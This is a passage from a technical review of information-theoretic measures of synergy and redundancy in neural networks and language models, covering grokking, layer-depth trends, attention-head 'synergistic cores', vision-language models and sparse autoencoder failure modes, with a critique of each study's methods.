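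One study trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, using 40% of the possible sums and five random seeds per setting. It grouped similar neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters, without a target variable. It used the lowest value as the measure of the network's synergy and the highest as the measure of its redundancy.

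Clauw and colleagues describe five phases of training when weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, is weak. Redundancy was high at first. Synergy then rose, fell, rose again, and finally declined as test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, synergy rose only once and the network generalised sooner. With much stronger weight decay, the network never grokked, and its synergy was lower. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking, but say that this needs more models and statistical tests.

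They also extracted the most synergistic clusters and retrained them with all other neurons set to zero. At the stronger weight decay, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the original. However, the remaining neurons did not perform very differently when retrained by themselves, which weakens the evidence that the synergistic clusters have a causal role.

The synergy may also be unrelated to the sum that the network has to compute, because the method measures it without a target. Clustering similar neurons hides the redundancy within each cluster, and the lowest of about a thousand O-information values describes one extreme group rather than the typical state of the layer.

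By 2023, other researchers had already explained grokking in more detail without using synergy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered trained networks and found that they perform modular addition with trigonometric identities. The circuit that does this grows gradually during the long plateau, and test accuracy jumps when the circuit is complete and the network removes the parts that memorised the training data. Varma and colleagues explain the change as competition between the memorising and generalising circuits under weight decay. They correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses the ability to generalise.

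The final drop in synergy might correspond to the removal of the memorising parts, but researchers cannot confirm this from the O-information alone because it doesn't show what any group of neurons computes. Its advantage is that they can calculate it without knowing the network's algorithm in advance.

### Opposite results about depth

Several of these studies also compared layers. In the classifiers of Ehrlich and colleagues, *C* was lower in later layers. Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten similar MNIST networks, again with three layers of five eight-level neurons, and used the digit as the target. The average degree of redundancy, the average number of single neurons that provide a piece of information, increased from layer to layer. The average degree of vulnerability, the average number of neurons that a piece of information cannot do without, decreased. Both results mean the class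 is easier to read from single neurons in later layers.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, had reached a similar conclusion without PID. They trained 50 networks per setting on MNIST and on FashionMNIST (images of clothing), and 35 per setting on CIFAR-10. They reduced each neuron to two states and measured its mutual information with the class. Single neurons carried more information in later layers, although the trend was less clear for CIFAR-10. A later layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than an earlier one, so they inferred that the information in its neurons overlaps more.

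Deletion experiments supported this inference. In the FashionMNIST networks, deleting the less informative half of the second layer's 100 neurons had almost no effect. In the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, classification failed completely only after about 250 of the most informative neurons were deleted, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

*Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance* reported the opposite in 2022. It covers 20 MNIST classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each group size, the authors searched for the groups with the lowest and highest O-information, always including the digit label in the group. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. They attributed the conflict with Amjad and colleagues to the inability of pairwise mutual information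 to measure synergy among many neurons.

| Study | Sizes of the layers compared | Quantity | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amjad and colleagues | 100, 100 (MNIST and FashionMNIST) | Information about the class in single neurons | Rises |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | 5, 5, 5 | *C*, about the digit | Falls |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | 5, 5, 5 | Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, about the digit | Redundancy rises, vulnerability falls |
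| Proca and colleagues | 2 inputs, then 10, 10 (logic gates) | Pairwise synergy about the next layer | Highest from the input to the first layer |
| *Higher-Order Mutual Information* | 20, 20, 20 | O-information of neurons and digit | From redundancy to synergy |

Layer width doesn't explain the disagreement, because the digit classifiers on both sides have layers of equal width. Width may explain the result of Proca and colleagues, who call their comparison preliminary because it doesn't control for the difference between two inputs and ten neurons. The choice of variables doesn't explain the disagreement either, since every study in the table uses single neurons or single inputs.

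The shift towards redundancy more likely comes from what each quantity measures. By Fano's inequality, each layer of a network with 99.9% training accuracy can be missing at most about 0.015 of the label's 3.3 bits, so the total information about the label is almost the same in every layer. If single neurons carry more information about the label in later layers, the sum of their separate contributions must exceed this total by a growing amount. That excess is the redundancy-synergy index, so the balance must shift towards redundancy, and looking at larger groups of neurons cannot reverse this.

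The O-information can still move in the opposite direction, because it also counts dependence among neurons that is unrelated to the label. For example, three neurons that all copy the slant of the handwriting have an O-information of +1 bit. Adding an unrelated label leaves it at +1, while the redundancy-synergy index for the label is zero. First-layer neurons receive input from overlapping sets of pixels, so they probably share a lot of information unrelated to the label, and later layers may discard it. The O-information would then fall with depth even as redundancy about the digit rises.

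The estimator may also contribute, because the 2022 study used the Gaussian copula, which measures only correlations. If the label enters as a number from 0 to 9, as the description suggests, the method treats digits as ordered quantities. A neuron that is on only for the digit 5 carries 0.47 bits about the label, but it has almost no correlation with the number because 5 is near the middle of the range. A weighted sum of ten such neurons, one per digit, recovers the number. The estimator would therefore detect information in the group that it misses in single neurons, which looks like synergy. Redundancy actually dominates, because the neurons carry 0.47 bits each, or 4.7 in total, about a label with only 3.3 bits of entropy. Neurons become more class-specific with depth, so the error would be largest in the last layer.

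The 2022 study also retrained its most synergistic groups from their initial weights and found a smaller loss of accuracy than for random groups or for neurons with high individual mutual information. This doesn't settle the question about depth, because groups with low O-information tend to contain neurons that don't duplicate each other, which helps a small network whether or not the neurons encode anything jointly.

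Different measures can give different results on the same activations. Ehrlich and colleagues calculated a second version of *C* from the directed differences of Reing and colleagues, which compare the average information in groups of successive sizes. This version stayed fairly high and showed no consistent order between layers. One reason may be that it doesn't separate unique from synergistic information. If five neurons each hold one independent bit, every step in group size adds one bit, so this version gives an average group size of 3, although each bit is available from a single neuron. A geometric measure, the number of dimensions that the activations locally occupy, also showed no consistent order between layers, but it doesn't take the label into account.

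Overall, the evidence suggests that redundancy about the class grows in small digit classifiers. An easy test of the explanation for the exception would be to calculate the O-information on the quantised networks with a categorical label, both with and without the dependence that remains once the label is known.

### Width and spare capacity

Gutknecht and colleagues attribute the trend with depth to spare capacity. Later layers contain less information about the input, so when they are as wide as earlier layers, they have more room to repeat that information. The researchers conjecture that this repetition makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

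They tested a related idea on autoencoders for face images, which compress each image into a narrow bottleneck layer, then reconstruct it. The target was the input image. They trained ten networks for each bottleneck size. With 12, 16 or 20 units in the bottleneck, smaller layers were less redundant and more vulnerable. In networks with a 128-unit bottleneck, decoder layers were more redundant than encoder layers of the same size.

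Bottleneck size affects the average degree of redundancy largely because of arithmetic. If the layer distinguishes all of the roughly 130,000 training images, its total information is about 17 bits, however wide it is. Each eight-level unit can carry at most 3 bits, so the average degree of redundancy can be at most about 2.1 (36/17) with 12 units, but can reach 22.6 with 128. Adding units that are as informative as the existing ones raises the average regardless of how the units encode the images. Comparing encoder and decoder layers is more useful because it holds layer size constant.

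### Training networks on the parts themselves

The studies described so far all measure atoms in networks trained for something else. Because *I*<sub>sx</sub> is differentiable, one can also train neurons to increase or decrease particular atoms. Networks of such neurons are called infomorphic, and *What should a neuron aim for?* trains them to classify images.

In an infomorphic network, each neuron has its own objective, a weighted sum of PID atoms. The target is the neuron's own output, and the sources are its feedforward, context and lateral inputs. The context input can carry the correct label during training. The lateral input carries the activity of other neurons in the same layer. One useful objective rewards information that the feedforward and context inputs share but the lateral input lacks. The neuron then learns something about the image that is relevant to the label and that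 its neighbours don't already encode.

Each neuron adjusts its weights using only these inputs, without the error signal that ordinary training sends backwards through the whole network. Researchers can also test what an atom does by changing its weight in the objective, to reward or penalise it, and observing the effect on accuracy. This avoids one weakness of the deletion experiments, where the neurons labelled synergistic may have carried unique information instead. But the test still depends on how the atoms are defined, and *I*<sub>sx</sub> assigns some synergy even to two neurons that each copy a separate bit.

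## What has been found in language and multimodal models

Language models have too many units for a full decomposition of a layer, so the 2026 studies of these models shrink the problem first. Some reduce each attention head to a single number and compare heads in pairs. Others treat an image and a question, or successive steps of written reasoning, as two sources. Only sources inside the network can provide evidence of distributed features, because synergy between an image and a question may be a property of the task, regardless of how the network handles it.

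### Information that persists over time

The most ambitious of these studies uses integrated information decomposition (ΦID), introduced earlier. For two attention heads, let *X*¹<sub>*t*</sub> and *X*²<sub>*t*</sub> be their activity when the model generates token *t*. ΦID divides the information that both heads now carry about both heads at the next token:

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}) .$$

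PID sorts this information by how the heads hold it at the current token: redundantly, uniquely in one head or the other, or synergistically. ΦID also sorts it by how they hold it at the next token, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. In Un₁→Un₁, only head 1 holds the information at both tokens. In Un₁→Red, information that only head 1 held becomes available from either head, as if the model had copied it. In Syn→Un₁, information that required both heads becomes available from head 1.

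Most applications to language models use only two of the sixteen atoms. Syn→Syn is information that requires both heads now and still requires both at the next token. Red→Red is information that either head provides now and either still provides at the next token. Both atoms describe how well the heads' activity predicts itself, and neither involves a class label, the next token or any other property of the text.

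### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, gave language models 60 prompts, ten from each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding. Each model wrote 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector, producing a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

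They then calculated Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of heads and averaged the results over the prompts. For each head, they averaged these values over all the pairs that include it, which gave one synergy value and one redundancy value. They then ranked the heads by each value and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the heads with the highest scores were in the middle layers, and those with the lowest were in the early and late layers. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, where they scored experts instead of heads. They call the middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern that Luppi and colleagues had found in human brain scans. In the brain, redundancy dominates in regions for sensation and movement, and synergy dominates in regions associated with complex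 thought.

In Pythia-1B, the score's peak in the middle layers appears gradually during training, so the pattern is not built into the architecture. In the earliest published snapshots of the model, the score has no clear relation to depth.

The researchers also treated the pairwise values as connection strengths in a network. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that short paths connect most heads, and the redundancy network was more modular, meaning that its heads form clusters. The brain data had shown the same contrast.

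To test whether the high-scoring heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads in order, starting with the most synergistic. In all four models tested, this changed the next-token probabilities more than removing heads in random order did. They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

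In the last experiment, the researchers trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. After reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems, the models with trained synergistic heads were the most accurate. Their advantage in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Supervised fine-tuning on another set of mathematics problems produced no significant differences. The researchers suggest that supervised training mainly makes a model memorise, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning helps it generalise.

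### What the synergy score measures

It is unclear which redundancy measure the study used. Its methods section gives the formula for *I*<sub>min</sub>, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use MMI with what appears to be the same public software. For an antichain α now and an antichain β at the next token, they take the redundancy, *I*<sub>∩</sub>(α→β), to be the smallest mutual information between any group in α and any group in β. Red→Red is then the smallest of four mutual informations, between each head now and each head at the next token. Syn→Syn follows from Möbius inversion on both sides of the arrow:

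$$\Pi(\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn})=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s(\alpha)\,s(\beta)\,I_\cap(\alpha\to\beta),$$

where *s* is +1 for {1,2} and {1}{2}, and −1 for {1} and {2}. Three pairs of binary heads show how these formulas behave. The values are in bits.

| Pair of heads | Red→Red | Syn→Syn |
|---|---|---|
| Identical heads that keep the same bit | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated heads that each keep their own bit | 0 | 2 |
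| Heads that change at random while their XOR stays the same | 0 | 1 |

Two unrelated heads score twice as high as a pair that holds a bit jointly. For the unrelated heads, the terms that start from {1,2} add up to 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. The terms that start from {1} or from {2} cancel. Those that start from {1}{2} add another bit, because each head carries 1 bit about the joint future and MMI treats these two different bits as the same. Negative values in other atoms keep the total at 2 bits. This is the two-bit copy problem again, now affecting both the present and the future. BROJA would find no synergy between the unrelated heads' present states and their joint future.

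The error also occurs when the heads aren't binary. For two unrelated heads with Gaussian norms, each with a correlation of 0.8 from one token to the next, Syn→Syn is 1.47 bits. The Gaussian estimator, which Zhang and colleagues use, would also miss the XOR in the table's bottom row.

A head may therefore rank as synergistic just because the size of its output changes slowly and independently of other heads. This could explain many of the study's other results. A head whose output rises and falls with that of many others is more likely to duplicate them, so removing it should harm the model less. A synergy network that depended mainly on each head's own persistence would not be expected to form clusters. The middle layers would still differ from the outer ones, in that their heads vary more independently.

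One could check this by pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different response, which preserves each head's persistence but destroys the relation between them. Any Syn→Syn that remained could not be information that the two heads carry jointly. Riedl and Rosas advise comparing such rankings with a null model. The closest comparison in the original study is with early snapshots of Pythia-1B, which differ from the trained model in other ways too.

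The ranks also don't show how much synergy or redundancy each head has. A quarter of the heads in any model will rank as the most synergistic, even if every head has more redundancy than synergy. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare models, they also rescale each profile to run from 0 to 1, so a tiny difference between layers in one model can look as large as a big difference in another.

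They acknowledge that recording only the norm is a simplification, and that they left out the MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters. The analysis also covers only pairs of heads, so it misses synergy among three or more. Even a correct Syn→Syn value would not identify a feature, because the target is the heads' own future activity.

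### Depth as an alternative explanation

Most of the high-scoring heads are in the middle layers, and none of the controls matches them for depth. The random heads come from all layers, and the redundant heads come mostly from the early and late ones. A better control would remove low-scoring heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones.

Without a matched control, the experiments by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the heads' synergy from that of their depth. They cite several papers in which removing or skipping middle layers did little harm. If that were true of their models, the depth of the synergistic heads would make the result harder to obtain. But they also cite evidence that middle layers are particularly important for generalisation.

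The same problem affects the fine-tuning experiment, which largely compares training the middle of the network with training its two ends. A *g* of 5.0 is too large to be chance, but it could reflect a difference between layers. The advantage over random heads is less certain, because with five runs per condition, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a *g* of 1.4 is 0 to 2.8.

The researchers also evaluated each run six times between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and reported the best accuracy, so they chose the checkpoint using the same benchmark they report. This raises accuracy in every condition, especially where accuracy fluctuates most. The supervised runs used a different set of training problems, so the lack of a difference there can't be attributed to the training method alone.

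### A partial replication

Zhang and colleagues computed the same two atoms in five models solving ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They subtracted the redundancy value itself, not its rank. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were again concentrated in the middle layers.

The other models fit less well. The synergistic region began earlier in Qwen3-4B and was broader in Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternated across the intermediate layers, and Gemma 3 12B had a broad, noisy profile. Zhang and colleagues count all five models as showing the same pattern because the strongest synergy is never in the outermost layers, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it peaks in the middle.

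They also analysed the MLP layers, again using norms. When they measured the MLP updates alone in Qwen3-8B, the balance shifted gradually from redundancy towards synergy with depth. A clear peak appeared only when they added the attention updates.

In Gemma 3 12B, removing synergistic heads did the most damage, removing random heads did less, and removing redundant heads did the least, the same order as in the original study. The experiment excluded the first and last layers, which removes only the most extreme differences in depth. It also used the original study's measure, so it cannot show whether the synergistic heads hold information jointly or just vary independently.

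A further test gives better evidence about what the middle layers do. The researchers made word sequences that follow a rule, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both have the form ABBA. They trained a linear classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the rule from what each layer adds to the model's running state, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifier transferred best in the middle layers, where it was also harder to recover which word the model had just read. The middle layers seem to add abstract information, but this is not evidence of synergy, because the classifier reads everything a layer adds at once and so does not show whether one head carries the rule or several carry it together.

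### Synergy between an image and a question

The two studies of vision-language models introduced earlier appear to reach opposite conclusions about synergy. Xiu and colleagues analysed 26 models with BROJA, taking both sources from the input embeddings.

Models with more synergy were more accurate on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning (rank correlation 0.75), and on POPE, a hallucination test that checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the image (0.74). The correlations were weaker on a set of medical questions (0.43) and on Reefknot, another hallucination test (0.36, not significant at the 5% level). Removing the image also reduced accuracy most in the models with the most synergy. This result partly follows from the method, because the synergy estimate already uses the model's answers when noise replaces the image.

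The researchers then followed the answer through the network with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state directly into predictions. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers and jumped at the final one. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 in its usual two stages. Synergy stayed low in the first stage, which only connects the image encoder to the language model, and rose in the second, when the model learns to follow instructions about images.

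Wu and colleagues applied partial information decomposition to LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using the activations of the image tokens and the question tokens in each layer as sources, rather than the inputs. They report that at the final layer, about 82% of the information was unique to the question tokens and less than 2% was synergistic.

Wu and colleagues' own results for LLaVA-1.5 give a higher figure for synergy, from 2.5% to 11% across the six tasks and about 6% of the average total. The totals, 14 to 32 bits, are hard to believe. If the target is the answer label, the total cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is only about 10 bits for a thousand equally likely answers. An appendix describes the target as the model's numerical score for the correct answer, but in a Gaussian model, 22 bits would mean predicting this score with an error of less than a millionth of its standard deviation.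 The numbers are at best useful for comparing layers, which is how Wu and colleagues recommend reading them.

The two studies can still both be right about where the synergy is, because they use different sources. Suppose the correct answer is the XOR of one bit in the image and one bit in the question. The inputs then carry the answer synergistically, whatever happens inside the model. Once the model moves the image bit into the question tokens and computes the XOR there, those tokens carry the answer by themselves. An analysis of the inputs still finds 1 bit of synergy, but an analysis of the final layer finds 1 bit unique to the question tokens.

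Wu and colleagues tested this account by preventing the question tokens in LLaVA-1.6 from reading the image tokens. They predicted that the information unique to the image tokens, the synergy and the total would increase. All three increased in two of the six tasks. In questions about spatial relations, for example, synergy rose by 26%. But the information unique to the question tokens also rose, by 8% and 4% in these two tasks. If the model normally obtained this information from the image by the blocked route, blocking that route should have reduced it. The researchers attribute the rise to compensation in later layers.

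Neither choice of sources can show whether one neuron or thousands hold the information, so neither study provides direct evidence about distributed features.

### Synergy between steps of reasoning

PID can also describe the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses a step of reasoning and all the text before it as the sources, and the final answer as the target. If the answer is 3*x* + 2*y*, a step that calculates 3*x* and another that calculates 2*y* provide the answer only when combined. A step that repeats an earlier calculation is redundant.

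To obtain enough samples, they had a language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. A separate small model converted the steps and the answer into embeddings. They sorted these into ten clusters and then calculated the BROJA decomposition. They call a step repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier text exceeds both its unique information and its synergy by a large enough margin. On a benchmark where redundant steps are labelled, this method reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% using the similarity between embeddings.

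The method generates far too few samples to estimate synergy reliably. With ten clusters for each source and for the answer, it needs 4,000 samples by the rule of thumb from the section on estimation, which is 80 times as many as it generates. Halder and colleagues also report that the number of repetitive steps has a rank correlation of 0.91 with reasoning length in QwQ-32B and 0.95 in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. These correlations arise partly because a longer text has more steps that can count as repetitive. The sources are written text and the embeddings come from another model, so the results don't show how the reasoning model encodes information internally.

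### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

In an October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas argue more broadly that an AI system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. Researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, for teams of AI agents that outperform single agents, and for people who do better with an AI system than either does alone. Such claims are hard to compare or dispute without a common criterion. An ability may also seem to appear suddenly only because of how a benchmark is scored, whereas synergy does not depend on the scoring.

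The synergistic core is their main example inside a model. Another example is an experiment by Riedl in which ten AI agents each propose a number, the sum has to match a hidden target, and the agents learn only whether it is too high or too low. Two tests of emergence gave positive results. One measures the synergy that pairs of agents carry about their joint future. The other is the earlier test that subtracts the predictive information of the parts from that of the whole, with the group's error treated as the whole. The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted a group's success, but neither did alone.

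These tests can give a positive result even when the agents do not interact. Suppose ten agents act independently and each agent's guess has a correlation of 0.8 with its next one. For Gaussian guesses with equal variance, the sum of the guesses carries 0.74 bits about its own next value. Each agent's guess carries only about 0.05 bits about that value, or 0.48 bits for all ten, so the second test gives +0.26 bits. The test on pairs is also positive if it uses MMI, for the same reason as with the unrelated heads. Riedl and Rosas report that the experiment's results held after controlling for each agent's persistence. In their guidelines, they advise researchers to rule out persistence and shared cues before attributing a positive result to interaction.

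They answer four alternative views. They argue that simpler measures such as mutual information are not enough because these mix synergy with redundancy, and that PID can clarify what a simpler test captures even when nobody calculates the atoms. They accept the O-information as a practical summary but say that interpreting it still requires distinguishing synergy from redundancy. They argue that other frameworks, such as hypergraphs and causal abstraction, describe the structure of interactions but do not show what type of information an interaction carries about a target. Whether transformers, teams of agents and human-AI pairs are too different to share a theory is, in their view, an empirical question that successful predictions could settle.

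They also predict that a reasoning model should show less synergy in each forward pass than its base model, because writing out intermediate steps should reduce how much information the model has to combine at once. They propose to test this with the difference between synergy and redundancy ranks. But this difference averages zero over the heads of every model, so it cannot show that one model has less synergy than another. The test needs the amount of synergy in bits, measured with the same estimator and null model for both models.

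The choice of redundancy measure is a more basic difficulty. Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory does not determine which parts, target, time scale or measure to use. Two parts that each hold a separate bit of the target are emergent according to MMI but not according to BROJA. The experiment with ten agents used *I*<sub>min</sub> and MMI as a robustness check, but these measures agree on this case, so the check could not have revealed the problem. In their guidelines, Riedl and Rosas now recommend adding a measure from a different family, so that the two can disagree. For two sources, a stricter criterion would avoid the choice by requiring a positive lower bound on synergy that holds for every non-negative measure.

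## Whether synergy reveals features that sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss a feature in two ways. Its latents may lack the information altogether, or they may spread it across several latents, so that no single one matches the feature. Researchers have documented both in language models. Synergy among neurons would be a useful sign of missed features only if it were high where SAEs fail and low where they succeed, and most of the known failures give little reason to expect this.

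### Absorption and splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on artificial activations with four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 represented the sum of both. This lowers the sparsity penalty because it reconstructs the activations equally well with one active latent instead of two. The researchers call this absorption.

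They found the same thing in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect classifier). But it did not respond to "short". A latent for that word responded instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. Switching this latent off made the model worse at naming the first letter, but not after the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from it. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The first-letter latents did not match a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on labelled activations) in any of Gemma's SAEs.

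Synergy among latents can reveal absorption, but synergy among neurons cannot, because the neurons carry the same information about first letters no matter which SAE is trained on them. In the artificial example, feature 0 is active for 25% of inputs and feature 1 for 5%. With a perfect dictionary, the latent for feature 0 carries all 0.81 bits about that feature, so there is no synergy. After absorption, the two latents carry 0.54 and 0.11 bits about feature 0 separately and 0.81 bits together, so every non-negative measure gives between 0.16 and 0.27 bits of synergy.

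However, harmless splitting looks the same. In splitting, one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with an uppercase L. These latents are easy to identify and may even be more useful than a single one, but the information about "starts with L" is again divided between two latents that are never active together.

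### Merged latents and different random seeds

A single latent can also combine several features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary of six latents needs two active latents for each object, while a dictionary of nine, with entries such as "blue square", needs only one. When they trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, an "Einstein" latent broke down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Small dictionaries also left out some information, since adding certain latents from a larger SAE improved their reconstructions.

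Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that SAEs merge concepts into one latent because the concepts often occur together. In their simplified model, if every latent stands for one concept, the average number of active latents plus the reconstruction error equals the average number of active concepts. With three active concepts and two active latents, the error is 1. An SAE can lower this sum by giving a shared latent to concepts that often co-occur. A merged latent may therefore reflect the statistics of the text, and does not show that the network treats the combination as a unit.

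For merged latents, synergy depends on how finely one defines the target. Suppose the nine coloured shapes are equally likely. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both preserve all the information about them. In the six-latent dictionary, "blue" has its own latent, but "blue square" requires two, with 0.11 to 0.31 bits of synergy between them. In the nine-latent dictionary, "blue square" has its own latent, but "blue" requires three, and at least 36% of the information about "blue" is unavailable from any one of them.

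*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. It matches the latents of two SAEs and counts a pair as shared if their directions are similar enough. The two SAEs shared 42% of about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any other run, and many of these were easy to interpret, so each run misses features that another finds. ReLU SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than SAEs that keep a fixed number of active latents.

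*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports more optimistic results. In SAEs for two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,000 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Some broad features that had split in medium-sized dictionaries came back in larger ones. The two results may well be compatible, because a small dictionary mostly learns common features, and these could persist while the many rarer latents of a large dictionary vary from run to run.

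Synergy among neurons doesn't depend on the SAE's random seed, so it cannot explain why one training run finds a feature and another doesn't. A researcher who measures synergy among latents would have to repeat the measurement over several runs before attributing the result to the network, because that synergy varies with the seed.

### Features with two or more dimensions

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. They found the circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and looking at what each group reconstructs. The SAE had kept the information, but no single latent represented a circle.

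They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, so finding a structure in a network does not show that the network can use it for a given task.

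Synergy could miss a circle like this entirely. If the seven days are equally spaced around the circle, with one of them on the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate takes four different values and carries 1.95 bits about the day. The vertical coordinate takes seven different values and carries all 2.81 bits by itself, so every non-negative measure gives zero synergy. If noise makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart, the horizontal coordinate becomes useful again and synergy can appear. The result therefore depends mainly on how precisely one records the activations.

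Engels and colleagues use an information measure that suits the problem better. They rotate the plane through all angles and record the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates. If this minimum is zero, the feature is two independent one-dimensional features. A second index checks whether the points are often close to a single line, as they would be if the plane held two features that never occur together. Neither index requires a target or depends on where the neurons' axes lie. Out of 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

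### Instability when features combine

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun itself with and without adjectives, using 200 phrases with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and longer descriptions switched off more. If latents worked like a list of properties, adding "yellow" to "shovel" would switch on latents for the colour without switching off any for the shovel.

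SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern, which suggests that absorption into a more specific latent does not fully explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model had often represented the property and then changed how or where it represented it. In SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, some loss is inevitable because a new latent can only switch on if another switches off.

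A synergy measure would detect this kind of dependence on context. Suppose a latent responds to shovels unless they are yellow. Half of the objects are shovels and half, independently, are yellow. The shovel latent carries 0.31 bits about whether the object is a shovel, and a "yellow" latent carries none. Together they carry 0.5 bits, because an inactive shovel latent rules out a shovel only when the object isn't yellow. Every non-negative measure gives 0.19 bits of synergy. But the synergy between these two latents gives no information about the missing half bit, which may be in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

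### What remains in the reconstruction error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make when reconstructing activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of this error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part probably includes linear features that the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents, but this part still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

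The name "nonlinear error" describes how this part of the error relates to the activation. It doesn't imply that the error contains XOR-like features. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so it could produce such an error even if all the features were linear. Choosing the latents' activations more carefully for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, which suggests that the encoder is not the main cause. The main cause is still unclear.

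Claflin proposes that an SAE's reconstruction error contains a separate space for "feature integration", which encodes how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second model uses a weighted sum of the latents and a term built from products of pairs of latents. It reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and training both models together reduced it by 41%.

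Most of this gain comes from a weighted sum of latents, which an SAE's decoder already computes. When Claflin trained the models one after the other, the weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of the correction and the products for 4.5%. The 23% is also relative to a reconstruction from only the 250 most active latents, which had an error of 0.367. Claflin gives an error of 0.136 for the SAE as originally trained, so some of the correction may just compensate for the latents left out. In a further experiment, changing one unit of the integration model affected formal and emotional vocabulary non-additively (*p* = 0.027), but Claflin had selected that unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to formality and emotion.

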